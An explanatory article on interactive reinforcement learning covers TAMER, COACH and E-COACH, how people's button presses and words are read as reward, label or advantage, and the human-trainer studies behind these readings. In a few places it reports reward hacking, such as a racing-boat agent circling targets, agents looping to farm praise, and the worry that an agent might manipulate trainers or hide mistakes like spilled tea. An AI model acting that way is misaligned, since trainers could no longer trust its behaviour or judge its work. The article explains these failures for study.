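# How interactive reinforcement learning agents learn from human approval, advice and correction

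## What does it mean for an agent to learn from approval and from words?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a person (the trainer) teaches a robot or computer program (the agent) while it acts. The trainer watches the agent and responds, perhaps by pressing a button for good or bad or by telling it what to change. An algorithm uses each response to adjust the agent's later behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a scoring rule, written in advance by a designer, instead of a trainer. The agent tries different actions and, over many attempts, comes to favor those that score well.

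*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) covers systems in which the trainer adds extra reward to an existing scoring rule, often to speed up learning, and others in which the trainer's responses are the agent's only reward. The second kind is more demanding because any mistake in the responses is then a mistake in the goal.

### A robot, a cup and a wet floor

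Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of tea across a room with a wet patch in the middle. It can cross the wet patch and risk a fall, take a long detour that wastes time, or take a short detour, as its owner would have done. The owner values these routes at 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and can give the robot feedback by pressing "good" or "bad" or by speaking.

The state, s, is the situation in which the agent has to choose, and S is the set of all possible states. The robot's state includes its position, the cup in its gripper and the water on the floor. An action, a, is anything the agent can do in that state, and the set of actions here is A = {wet floor, long detour, short detour}. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose, usually a probability for each action, π(a | s). A robot that has learned nothing yet might give each route a probability of one third.

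After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number r = R(s, a). It tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time rather than the next one alone, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

OpenAI's introductory *Part 1* explains discounting with the everyday preference for cash now over cash later. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with three squares in a column and a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the reward from its next step, so it has a reason to move only from the bottom square. With γ = 1, going up from the middle square is worth as much as going down, because the agent can always turn round and collect the same reward later. With γ = 0.9, going down is worth 0.9 and going up only 0.9³, about 0.73, so the agent takes the shortest path.

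The action value, Q, is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[G | first state s, first action a, then policy π]

For the robot, the choice of route settles everything that follows, so the three action values are simply 0, 1 and 2. Averaging them with the policy's own probabilities gives the value of the state, V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), which is how well the robot does there as things stand. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

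A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A beginner robot that picks routes at random has V = 1, so the long detour has an advantage of 0. If the robot usually crosses the wet floor, V is close to 0 and the long detour's advantage is about +1. Once the robot takes the short detour nearly every time, V is close to 2 and the long detour's advantage is about −1. The advantage changes because the robot's behavior changes, even though the detour stays the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument with three unnamed actions and concludes that a trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would praise a mediocre action early in training and punish it later. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do this.

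### Why anyone would teach an agent by hand

A simple reward function for delivering the cup can leave out things the owner cares about. Suppose a designer gives the robot 10 points for a delivered cup and subtracts one point per second. If the wet floor takes four seconds, the short detour six and the long detour nine, the routes earn 6, 4 and 1 points whenever the robot stays upright. Unless it falls often, the robot will learn to prefer the wet floor, the route its owner likes least. The designer can add a penalty for water, but will then have to account for the rug, the cat and the tea that spills when the robot corners too fast.

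Real agents have failed in similar ways. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that drove a boat in a racing game and learned that hitting targets along the track brought more reward than heading for the finish. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) mention another that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted.

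Experts do not have a reliable method for designing a reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight self-driving publications whose authors explained in correspondence how they had arrived at their reward. All eight had started from a weighted sum and then adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Of the ten papers studied most closely, only one had fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. The sample is tiny and five years old, but unpublished work is probably not much more systematic. Reward design is also hard in simple settings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a tool for choosing between reward functions on 11 practitioners. It used a modified version of a simple test world called Hungry-Thirsty, because earlier work had shown practitioners struggling there.

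Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem itself, and that there may be no true reward function when the judgement is a matter of taste.

Learning from human feedback bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Misstating the reward may be harmless in a racing game, but it can lead a care robot or a car to injure someone. A trainer can use feedback to state the goal piece by piece, as the agent's behaviour reveals what the first statement left out. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this an early step toward alignment, but they also report the objection that an agent that learns from a person's reactions may learn to manipulate the person or exploit errors in their judgement. For example,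 an owner may praise a robot that has spilled tea behind the sofa because the spill is out of sight.

Approval is attractive as a teaching signal because judging an action is easier than performing it. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the trainer doesn't need to know the solution, only to judge from an action's result whether it was the right one to take. For example, someone who can't program a robot gripper can still see that it has spilled the tea. Learning from demonstrations requires a person who can do the task well, and Kaufmann and colleagues say it is hard to train an agent this way to outperform its demonstrator.

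MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers have used simple positive and negative signals to teach animals to guide the blind and locate mines at sea. This is fair proof that simple signals can produce rich behaviour, but a weaker basis for predicting what machines will learn. In the same paper, they acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning algorithms had had limited success when a person gave the reward.

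Kaufmann and colleagues think it is usually impractical for a person to replace the reward function entirely, because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to assign numbers consistently. Much of the research on interactive learning is an attempt to help agents learn more from fewer or rougher signals.

### Approval, ratings, advice and correction

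Trainers can respond to the robot in at least four ways.

| Signal | When it comes | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Binary approval | During or after the action | Presses "bad" as the robot rolls onto the wet floor |
| Numeric rating | During or after the action | Gives the long detour 5 out of 10 |
| Advice | Before the action | Says "go round the table on the left" |
| Correction | After the action | Says "you should have taken the short way round" |

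Binary approval and numeric ratings are evaluative feedback, which judges what the agent did without telling it what to do instead. Advice and correction are directive because they name an action or a change. A correction is also partly evaluative. Najar and Chetouani (2020) explain in *Reinforcement learning with human advice* that it implies the action was wrong and then supplies the right one.

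Researchers use these words inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani themselves use "advice" for everything a teacher can communicate without performing the task, and they complain that "feedback" sometimes means only evaluation and sometimes correction. Distinguishing advice from correction by time is still useful, because the timing changes what the algorithm has to do. Advice concerns the agent's current state, while a correction or a late button press concerns a state it has already left. If the owner presses "bad" when the robot is halfway across the room, the complaint may be about the route, the speed or the angle of the cup. Working out which past action the feedback refers to is called the credit assignment problem.

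Even the simplest signals vary. In the systems that Najar and Chetouani review, some trainers choose between −1 and 1, some can give any value in between, and some can only praise ("Good!", "Bravo!"). Trainers may give the signal by button, speech or gesture, or through electrodes on the scalp.

So feedback in words can be either evaluative or directive. Saying "well done" gives an agent the same kind of binary approval as pressing a button. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training language-model agents on the replies they get, gives two examples. A user who writes "Thanks, looks good" only judges the agent's work, whereas one who writes "you should have checked the file first" tells the agent both that it did badly and how to do better.

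How much of such a sentence's meaning is kept depends on the program that receives it. Metz and colleagues describe the crudest treatment, a sentiment classifier that turns each remark into −1, 0 or +1 and discards the rest. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes one system that reduces a person's live remarks to immediate reward, and another that keeps the content of spoken instructions by mapping them to driving actions for a self-driving car.

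Speech also lets people teach general rules, which buttons do not. Metz and colleagues imagine an owner telling a household robot that a certain type of wooden surface always needs a special cleaner. This rule applies even to tables the robot has not seen yet, and it is not feedback on anything the robot has done. In the cup example, the equivalent would be "keep off wet floors when you are carrying something", which is advice for a whole class of states.

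All four signals differ from the usual one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for tuning language models. In RLHF, a person usually picks the better of two outputs, which doesn't show whether either was acceptable. These comparisons normally train a separate reward model, and the agent continues without waiting for the person's answer.

### From the Advice Taker to the chat log

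Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might be taught much as a child is, and in 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. Reinforcement learners began taking advice in the 1990s. In work surveyed by Najar and Chetouani, Clouse and Utgoff rewarded an agent in 1992 for actions its trainer had proposed, and Maclin and Shavlik let people write advice as if-then rules in 1996. Cobot, a software agent from 2001, took its reward from many users at once. Button-trained agents became a research field after 2009 with TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's signal, and later COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues built in 2017 on the idea that the signal resembles the advantage. That same year, Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent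 Human Feedback* (2019) brought COACH to deep networks, with feedback of −1, 0 or 1. Language models then made it possible to learn from what users type anyway. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on conversations with real users, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does the same with the follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of real chats. Wang and colleagues built a system that updates a model while people use it, and found that it adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions, but the users were simulated. In August 2026, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* extended the approach to the logs of real shoppers, whose comments the paper describes as sparse and noisy. The three language-model projects that used real people's words all learned from recordings, so the person who watches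 the agent and reacts on the spot, as the robot's owner does, appears mostly in the older experiments.

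## What do people mean when they press "good" or "bad"?

When the robot takes the long detour and its owner presses "good", the press could be a reward for the robot, a judgement of the route, or a sign that the robot is doing better than usual. The owner may never have thought about which. An algorithm has to assume one of these meanings before it can learn from the press, and each assumption changes the robot's behaviour differently.

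### One press, three updates

Ordinary reinforcement learning would treat the press as a reward. Each "good" adds +1 to the return for the robot's current route, and the robot learns to favour the route with the highest return, so the number of presses matters as much as their sign. Suppose the owner presses "good" once a second while the robot stays dry. With no discounting, the long detour takes nine seconds and earns 9, while the short detour takes six seconds and earns 6, so the robot learns to take the long one.

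A press can also be a label, meaning that the action was right or wrong. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built two learning algorithms on the idea that feedback is a form of communication and not a numeric reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, published in 2019, write the label reading as Bayesian inference about the target, the policy that the trainer has in mind:

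P(target | presses) ∝ P(target) × P(press₁ | target) × P(press₂ | target) × …

Suppose each of the three routes is equally likely to be the target at first, and the owner presses the correct button nine times out of ten. One "good" for the long detour raises its probability from 33% to 82%. If the owner later presses "bad" for the same detour, the two presses cancel and every route is back at 33%.

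MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on the assumption that each press is an estimate of the advantage. The advantage of the long detour falls from positive to negative as the robot improves, so an early "good" and a late "bad" for that route need not conflict. Together they rank all three routes, and the label calculation loses this ranking. After the "good", COACH's update moves probability from the wet floor to the long detour, and after the "bad", it moves probability from the long detour to the short one.

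### Circling instead of arriving

The reward reading is the easiest to test, because it has a known way of going wrong. Suppose the owner gives +1 for every step towards the table, a milder −0.5 for every step away, and +10 for delivering the cup, which ends the task. A robot one step short of the table can deliver and collect 10. It can also step back, step forward and repeat this for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second plan is worth

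−0.5 + 0.99 × 1 − 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.99³ × 1 − … = (0.99 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 24.6

so the tea never arrives. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain. At a discount factor of 0.9 the loop is worth only about 2.1 and the robot delivers. The owner could also break the loop by punishing each backward step as hard as she rewards each forward one, or by praising nothing except the delivery.

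*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that, of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the 46 trained agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris, and they still mostly praised. When praise outweighs punishment, an agent can earn more by repeating a loop of actions than by reaching its goal. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, which is hard to match with a single burst of praise at the goal.

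Knox and Stone then took the recorded feedback of 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley, fitted a model to each person's feedback, and let an agent maximise the model's predictions. With no discounting, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. These people had originally trained an agent that maximised only the next bit of feedback, so they might have pressed differently for one that also counted later feedback. A second experiment tested this by having people train such an agent live. The agent was a small robot looking for water in a maze of 30 squares, and 42 trainers each worked with one of five discount factors. The more weight the robot gave to later rewards, the less often it reached the water, and 35 of the 42 trainers' reward models contained at least one positive cycle. Some trainers adapted. At discount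 factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

Treating feedback as reward can work in some tasks. Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start each time it found the water and let rewards keep accumulating across trips, so arriving no longer stopped it from collecting reward. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 then learned about as well as short-sighted ones. They had also learned something about the goal itself, which is an advantage over treating feedback as labels for single actions. When the usual path was blocked, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots at 0.99 still found the water, while none did with a discount factor below 0.9. But the maze was tiny, and the algorithm could recalculate the value of every square many times per step. Performance fell when the researchers used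 a version that mostly updated nearby squares.

### Do people mean to pay or to tell?

A person could create a positive cycle by accident while still thinking of praise as a reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task to test whether this happens, and the 2019 paper extended it. A cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid has to walk up the left side and along the top to its house without entering the garden, which covers the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 different dogs make one move each and responded to each move on a slider from a mild shock (−1) through "doing nothing" to a few treats (+1).

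A dog that walked two steps up, one right, two down through the garden and one left would be back at the start. The average trainer's responses along this loop added up to +1.20, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave it a positive total. Most also thought that dogs care about future praise. Asked afterwards, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. So most of the trainers were rewarding the dog for a route that led away from the house, on terms they thought a dog would accept.

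Ho and colleagues grouped the trainers by their pattern of responses. Fifteen behaved much as the label reading predicts, praising correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they probably understood the task. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later, though this is a guess. That strategy does not fit neatly with the idea that each press labels a single action. Thomaz and Breazeal had already found trainers using a reward channel to guide and encourage an agent.

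The slider's verbal options, scolding and praise, do not seem to explain why people used it to send messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half using only physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only verbal ones. Positive cycles appeared in 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, is consistent with this, since people expected a punishment that conveys a message but costs the offender nothing to work as well as one that imposes a cost.

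The most demanding test used agents that actually learned from the feedback. In three versions of the task, 180 people each spent ten "days" training a dog or a cartoon child controlled by one of six algorithms. Four algorithms treated feedback as reward to maximise, and two treated it as labels from which to infer the target policy. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the label learners to go all the way to the goal. The reward maximisers tended to walk about on the path collecting praise. Their trainers could see this but did not reduce praise for intermediate steps any more than the other trainers did. Simulated trainers that gave praise only at the goal taught all six algorithms successfully, so the obstacle was the people's feedback rather than the task.

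Some of the same researchers later found evidence that complicates the case for labels. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analysed how 305 people taught virtual dogs to go home from any of four tiles in a row. Some dogs learned from labels, and others maximised reward with discount factors of 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9. An ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average for every kind of dog. People did better with reward maximisers that had lower discount factors, which made them more short-sighted, and the most short-sighted ones were easier to teach than the label learner.

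The result is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0 ignores future rewards. It therefore can't gain from repeating a cycle of actions, and it treats each press as a score for one action. The task may also have suited it, since the dog started next to its house, so the trainer had to lure it away and then reverse the lesson. If a full-strength "good" is followed by an equal "bad", the label learner in this experiment returns to a tie between left and right, while the short-sighted reward learner goes from 0.9 to −0.81 and changes direction. The trainers could also see the dog's current preferences on a "brain scanner", which few robot owners will have. Both studies are evidence against the idea that people give praise as a reward for the learner to accumulate over a long future.

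### The same step, praised and punished

Treating feedback as a label or a short-sighted reward means assuming that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback, whatever the agent did earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption in 2017 with another virtual dog, in a task that closely resembles the cup problem. People recruited online had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

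After every step, the trainer moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. It started each time at zero, labelled "Do Nothing", with punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock marked on one side and praise and treats on the other. The dog made three trips from the same starting square, and its behaviour was fixed in advance, regardless of the feedback. On the first two trips its behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on its group. On the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that third trip, which was the same step in all three groups.

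| Behaviour on the first two trips | Sign of the advantage of the alright route | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when the dog had been trampling the green and to punish it otherwise. If feedback depended only on the step, the three groups should have responded in roughly the same way. All three averages differed from zero in statistical tests, and the group with the bad dog differed from each of the other two. This is good evidence that an agent's past behaviour can change the sign of a trainer's feedback, and it counts against any algorithm that assumes a fixed judgement for each action.

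It is weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage. A dog that repeats its usual alright route is doing no better or worse than its policy, so its advantage is zero, yet this group gave the most negative feedback. The dog that had got worse should have received the most negative feedback, but its average was slightly milder. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps people were losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving. They may also have compared it with the good dog they had seen in the examples. That would mean the alright group judged the dog against a standard, while the group whose dog had started out bad compared it with its past behaviour. In the bad group, the mean was well below the median and the standard deviation was 22.2, so some trainers evidently punished the improvement.

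A single grid with one critical step is not enough to show which comparison people make. The trainers were also told how good their dog was, whereas the robot's owner has to work this out by watching. People seem able to do this, since ratings of a dog's ability correlated at about 0.95 with its true ability in one of Ho and colleagues' experiments. Nobody in the 2017 study trained a dog that responded to them, or trained one for more than three short trips. The study also cannot show whether the effect holds in a task with thousands of situations, where a trainer may have no clear idea of what the agent usually does.

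### Why praise fades

The advantage reading also predicts that praise for a correct action should shrink as the agent learns it. If a robot picks routes at random, the short detour has an advantage of 1. If it takes the short detour 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two routes, the advantage is 0.15. Once it always takes the short detour, the advantage is 0 and the praise should stop.

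Trainers do give less praise over time. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that improved in a preset way for four days and then did everything right for a week. Praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to +1. It was still 0.43 on the twelfth day, although a trainer following the advantage would have stopped long before. That day the dog also performed a six-step loop through the garden as a test, which earned an average of only 0.19, not distinguishable from zero. In a shorter version with just two perfect days, the loop had earned 0.67. Ho and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that some trainers were weaning the dog off rewards.

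Praise may also fade because trainers get tired or bored. In most training sessions the two explanations can't be separated, because the agent improves as the trainer tires. The virtual-dog study avoids this problem, since all three groups had watched the same number of trips before the critical step, and fatigue would make people press less often rather than turn praise into punishment. The study shows that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but not that this dependence is why praise fades in a long session.

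In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students train a Tetris player by pressing keys for praise and punishment. In one condition, the agent chose moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent, and these trainers gave more feedback overall. Exhaustion alone can't explain why trainers slowed down, because they were evidently able to press more when the play got worse. Boredom might explain it, if a run of bad moves caught their attention again. Knox and colleagues also compared 27 people who knew they were teaching with 30 who thought they were criticising a recording. Their main hypothesis was that the teachers would sharply reduce their feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, but the two groups gave feedback about equally often.

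When an owner presses "good" less often on a route the robot has taken correctly for a week, the robot's response should depend on why. If she is satisfied, the robot should carry on as before. If she has stopped watching, the missing presses are not evidence about the route, and she may also fail to press "bad" when the robot later makes a mistake.

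## How does an agent turn approval into a policy?

A press is a single number, but the robot needs a probability for every route. TAMER (2009) and COACH (2017) started the main families of methods for turning presses into these probabilities. TAMER uses the presses to train a model that predicts the owner's feedback, and the robot takes the action the model rates highest. COACH uses each press to raise or lower the probability of the action the robot has just taken, without predicting feedback. The same presses can lead a TAMER robot and a COACH robot to different routes. A third approach, which includes the Advise algorithm, treats presses as evidence about which action is correct.

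### Predicting the trainer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward can arrive long after the decision that earned it, so the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that an attentive trainer removes most of this problem because she considers an action's likely consequences when she judges it. The owner sees the robot turn towards the wet floor, foresees the fall and presses "bad" at once. TAMER therefore treats her press as a label on what the robot has just done and does not factor in feedback that might follow later.

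Learning then becomes a prediction problem. TAMER assumes that the trainer's feedback follows some function H(s, a) and builds an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a). In the original version the estimate is a weighted sum, Ĥ = w · f, where f is a list of numbers describing the state and action and w is a list of weights. When the trainer gives feedback h, the algorithm corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

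error = h − w · f

w ← w + α × error × f

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Suppose the robot has one weight per route, all starting at 0, and a learning rate of 0.3. It tries the long detour and the owner presses "good" (+1). The error is 1, so the prediction for that route rises to 0.3, and the robot will now take it every time because the other two are still at 0. If the owner later gets impatient and presses "bad" (−1), the error is −1.3 and the prediction falls to −0.09, which is below the other two, so the robot tries a different route on the next trip.

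TAMER explores this way without choosing actions at random. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both tasks they tried, but it can fail when the trainer doesn't know about a better action. For example, an owner who has never noticed the second door won't guide the robot through it.

When the trainer is silent, TAMER leaves its predictions unchanged, because she may have looked away or be satisfied. It can also learn from little feedback, since its predictions of her approval only have to rank the actions correctly. A robot that predicts approval of 0.3 and 0.1 for two routes makes the same choice as one that correctly predicts 1 and 0.5.

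Knox and Stone tested TAMER with people who trained their agents by pressing two keys. Nine of them taught an agent to play Tetris. After two practice runs each, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games in the researchers' own attempts. Other published methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but took 3,000 games or more to reach their peak. TAMER's agents learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, and most trainers quit by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could teach the agent nothing more. The averages are rough, since there were only nine trainers and one game of 809 lines noticeably raised the mean for game nine, but the difference in learning speed is too large for that to explain.

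Another 19 people taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. On average, their agents did better than a version of Sarsa tuned to learn within three episodes. They also beat a version tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

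### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

Many reinforcement learning algorithms combine an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates how well things usually go. After each step, the critic produces a number showing how much better or worse the result was than expected. On average, that number equals the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if people's feedback also resembles the advantage, a human trainer can replace the critic.

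The mathematics comes from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters, θ. If ρ is the discounted return the agent can expect, it rises fastest when θ moves in the direction

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits each state and ∇ means the slope with respect to θ. Putting the advantage in place of Q gives the same direction. The two differ by V(s), which is the same for every action, and because the probabilities always add up to 1, their slopes add up to 0 and V(s) drops out. The agent can't try every action in every state at once, so COACH makes a small correction after each action it takes:

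θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The trainer's feedback, f, replaces the advantage. Dividing by π(a | s) gives extra weight to rare actions, which makes up for the trainer judging them less often.

For the robot with the cup, let each route have a preference number, θ, and let a softmax turn the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

With this formula, the slope term in COACH's update is 1 − π(a) for the route the robot took and −π(b) for each of the others. If all three preferences start at 0, each route has a probability of one third. The robot takes the long detour, the owner presses "good" (+1), and the learning rate is 0.3:

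- long detour: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2
- wet floor and short detour: 0 − 0.3 × 1/3 = −0.1 each
- new probability of the long detour: e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 2e^−0.1) = 1.221 / 3.031 ≈ 0.40

The other two routes drop to about 0.30 each. After the same press, a TAMER robot would take the long detour every time, but this one is only slightly more likely to take it than before.

The difference from TAMER matters more when the owner's standards change. The routes are still worth 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how one press on the long detour affects a robot that usually crosses the wet floor and one that usually takes the short detour.

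| | Bad robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of wet floor, long detour, short detour | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |
| Value of the state, V | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| Advantage of the long detour | 1 − 0.15 = +0.85 | 1 − 1.85 = −0.85 |
| Owner's press | Good (+1) | Bad (−1) |
| Probabilities after one update | 0.86, 0.08, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.93 |

Both presses improve the COACH robot because each has the same sign as the action's advantage at that point. TAMER treats them as contradictory labels for the same action, so the second mostly erases the first. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards and chose a learning rule that could adapt to changing feedback, but it adapts by overwriting what it learned earlier.

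If the trainer's feedback equals Q or the advantage exactly, the basic COACH update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. But the exact advantage is hard to give, because it depends on the agent's action probabilities, which the trainer can only guess by watching it. In the virtual-dog study, people's feedback matched the advantage in sign for some groups, but not in size.

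### A ball, a cylinder and a Wii controller

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. No one can judge 30 decisions a second, so this version, Real-time COACH, spreads each press over recent actions using an eligibility trace, a fading record of what the robot has just done:

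e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay rate, λ, sets how fast the record fades. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give +1, −1 or +4, and the algorithm shifted each press back by about a fifth of a second to allow for the trainer's reaction time. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in about half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve and one press could reinforce a long chain of behaviour.

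One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Three of them they called "flat":

- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- back away from a near ball and turn away from a far one
- follow the ball

The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and did the same separately with the cylinder. The trainer then set out both objects so that the robot would travel back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave a +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

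COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including checks that the behaviour worked. TAMER learned only the three flat ones. It kept forgetting earlier lessons as it learned new ones, and after the cylinder training it drifted off course on the way to the ball. It could not learn from the lure because it applies feedback only to actions from the last fraction of a second.

MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER treats a press as the correct value for its prediction. They demonstrated this with a robot that had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by pressing "good" many times in quick succession, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed, but it drove off after the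 trainer rewarded it with a single press.

Suppose TAMER predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward. If the trainer gives +1 for staying, the error is 1 − 5 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.3, the prediction for staying drops to 3.8, so driving forward now has the higher prediction. The praise worked as a punishment because it was less than predicted. A trainer who praises less warmly as the robot improves, as described earlier, could slowly untrain a TAMER robot this way. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

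The comparison of the five behaviours is more a demonstration than a test, because one person who had helped design COACH did all the training and the paper gives no scores. The unlearning follows from the update rule regardless of who trains the agent, so it is better established.

### When does COACH converge?

The original convergence argument covers COACH's basic update, without the eligibility traces that the TurtleBot needed. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the update with a trace under three kinds of feedback. Under reward feedback, the trainer scores how desirable the latest step was, ignoring the future. Under policy feedback, she gives 1 if the action matches her intended policy and 0 if it doesn't. Under advantage feedback, she gives the action's advantage.

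With a trace, each piece of feedback also adjusts the actions that came before it. This credits each action with all the feedback that follows it, so the algorithm adds up future rewards even if the trainer never thinks about them. Original COACH does this without a discount factor. Suppose one choice earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, while the other earns 10 now and nothing later. The first is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but original COACH always ranks it higher. Shah and colleagues conclude that original COACH can therefore settle on a poor policy under reward or policy feedback.

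Their corrected version, E-COACH (episodic COACH), starts a new trace for every episode, lets it accumulate without fading, and multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback to a local optimum or a saddle point (where the slope is zero but some change would still improve the policy), which isn't necessarily the best policy. For advantage feedback, the proof relies on the advantages of an agent's later actions averaging zero under its own policy, so crediting them to earlier actions adds noise to the updates without biasing them.

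All of this assumes a trainer who responds to every step, instantly and without mistakes. The argument for policy feedback also assumes that the trainer keeps giving 1s for as long as the agent behaves correctly. If delivering the cup ends the task, a robot one step short of the table gets 1 by delivering it. The robot gets more by stepping back and then walking forward twice, which totals 0 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97 at a discount factor of 0.99. This is a milder form of the positive reward cycle. Scoring the wrong step −1 instead of 0 removes this incentive.

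Shah and colleagues also compared algorithms in a ten-by-ten grid world with a simulated trainer. E-COACH and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises long-term reward, did well under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly under reward feedback, as expected of an agent that considers only the next press, and had some difficulty with advantage feedback. So E-COACH, unlike TAMER, can learn from a trainer who doesn't think ahead. Ho and colleagues' experiments suggest that few people give pure one-step rewards, which makes this advantage less important in practice.

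### From prepared features to raw pixels

Early TAMER and COACH agents did not have to interpret raw images. The TurtleBot's software, for example, reduced each camera frame to a few numbers describing where it detected pink or orange. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to extend TAMER to screen images from the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases a ball and can make it swerve once on its way to the pins.

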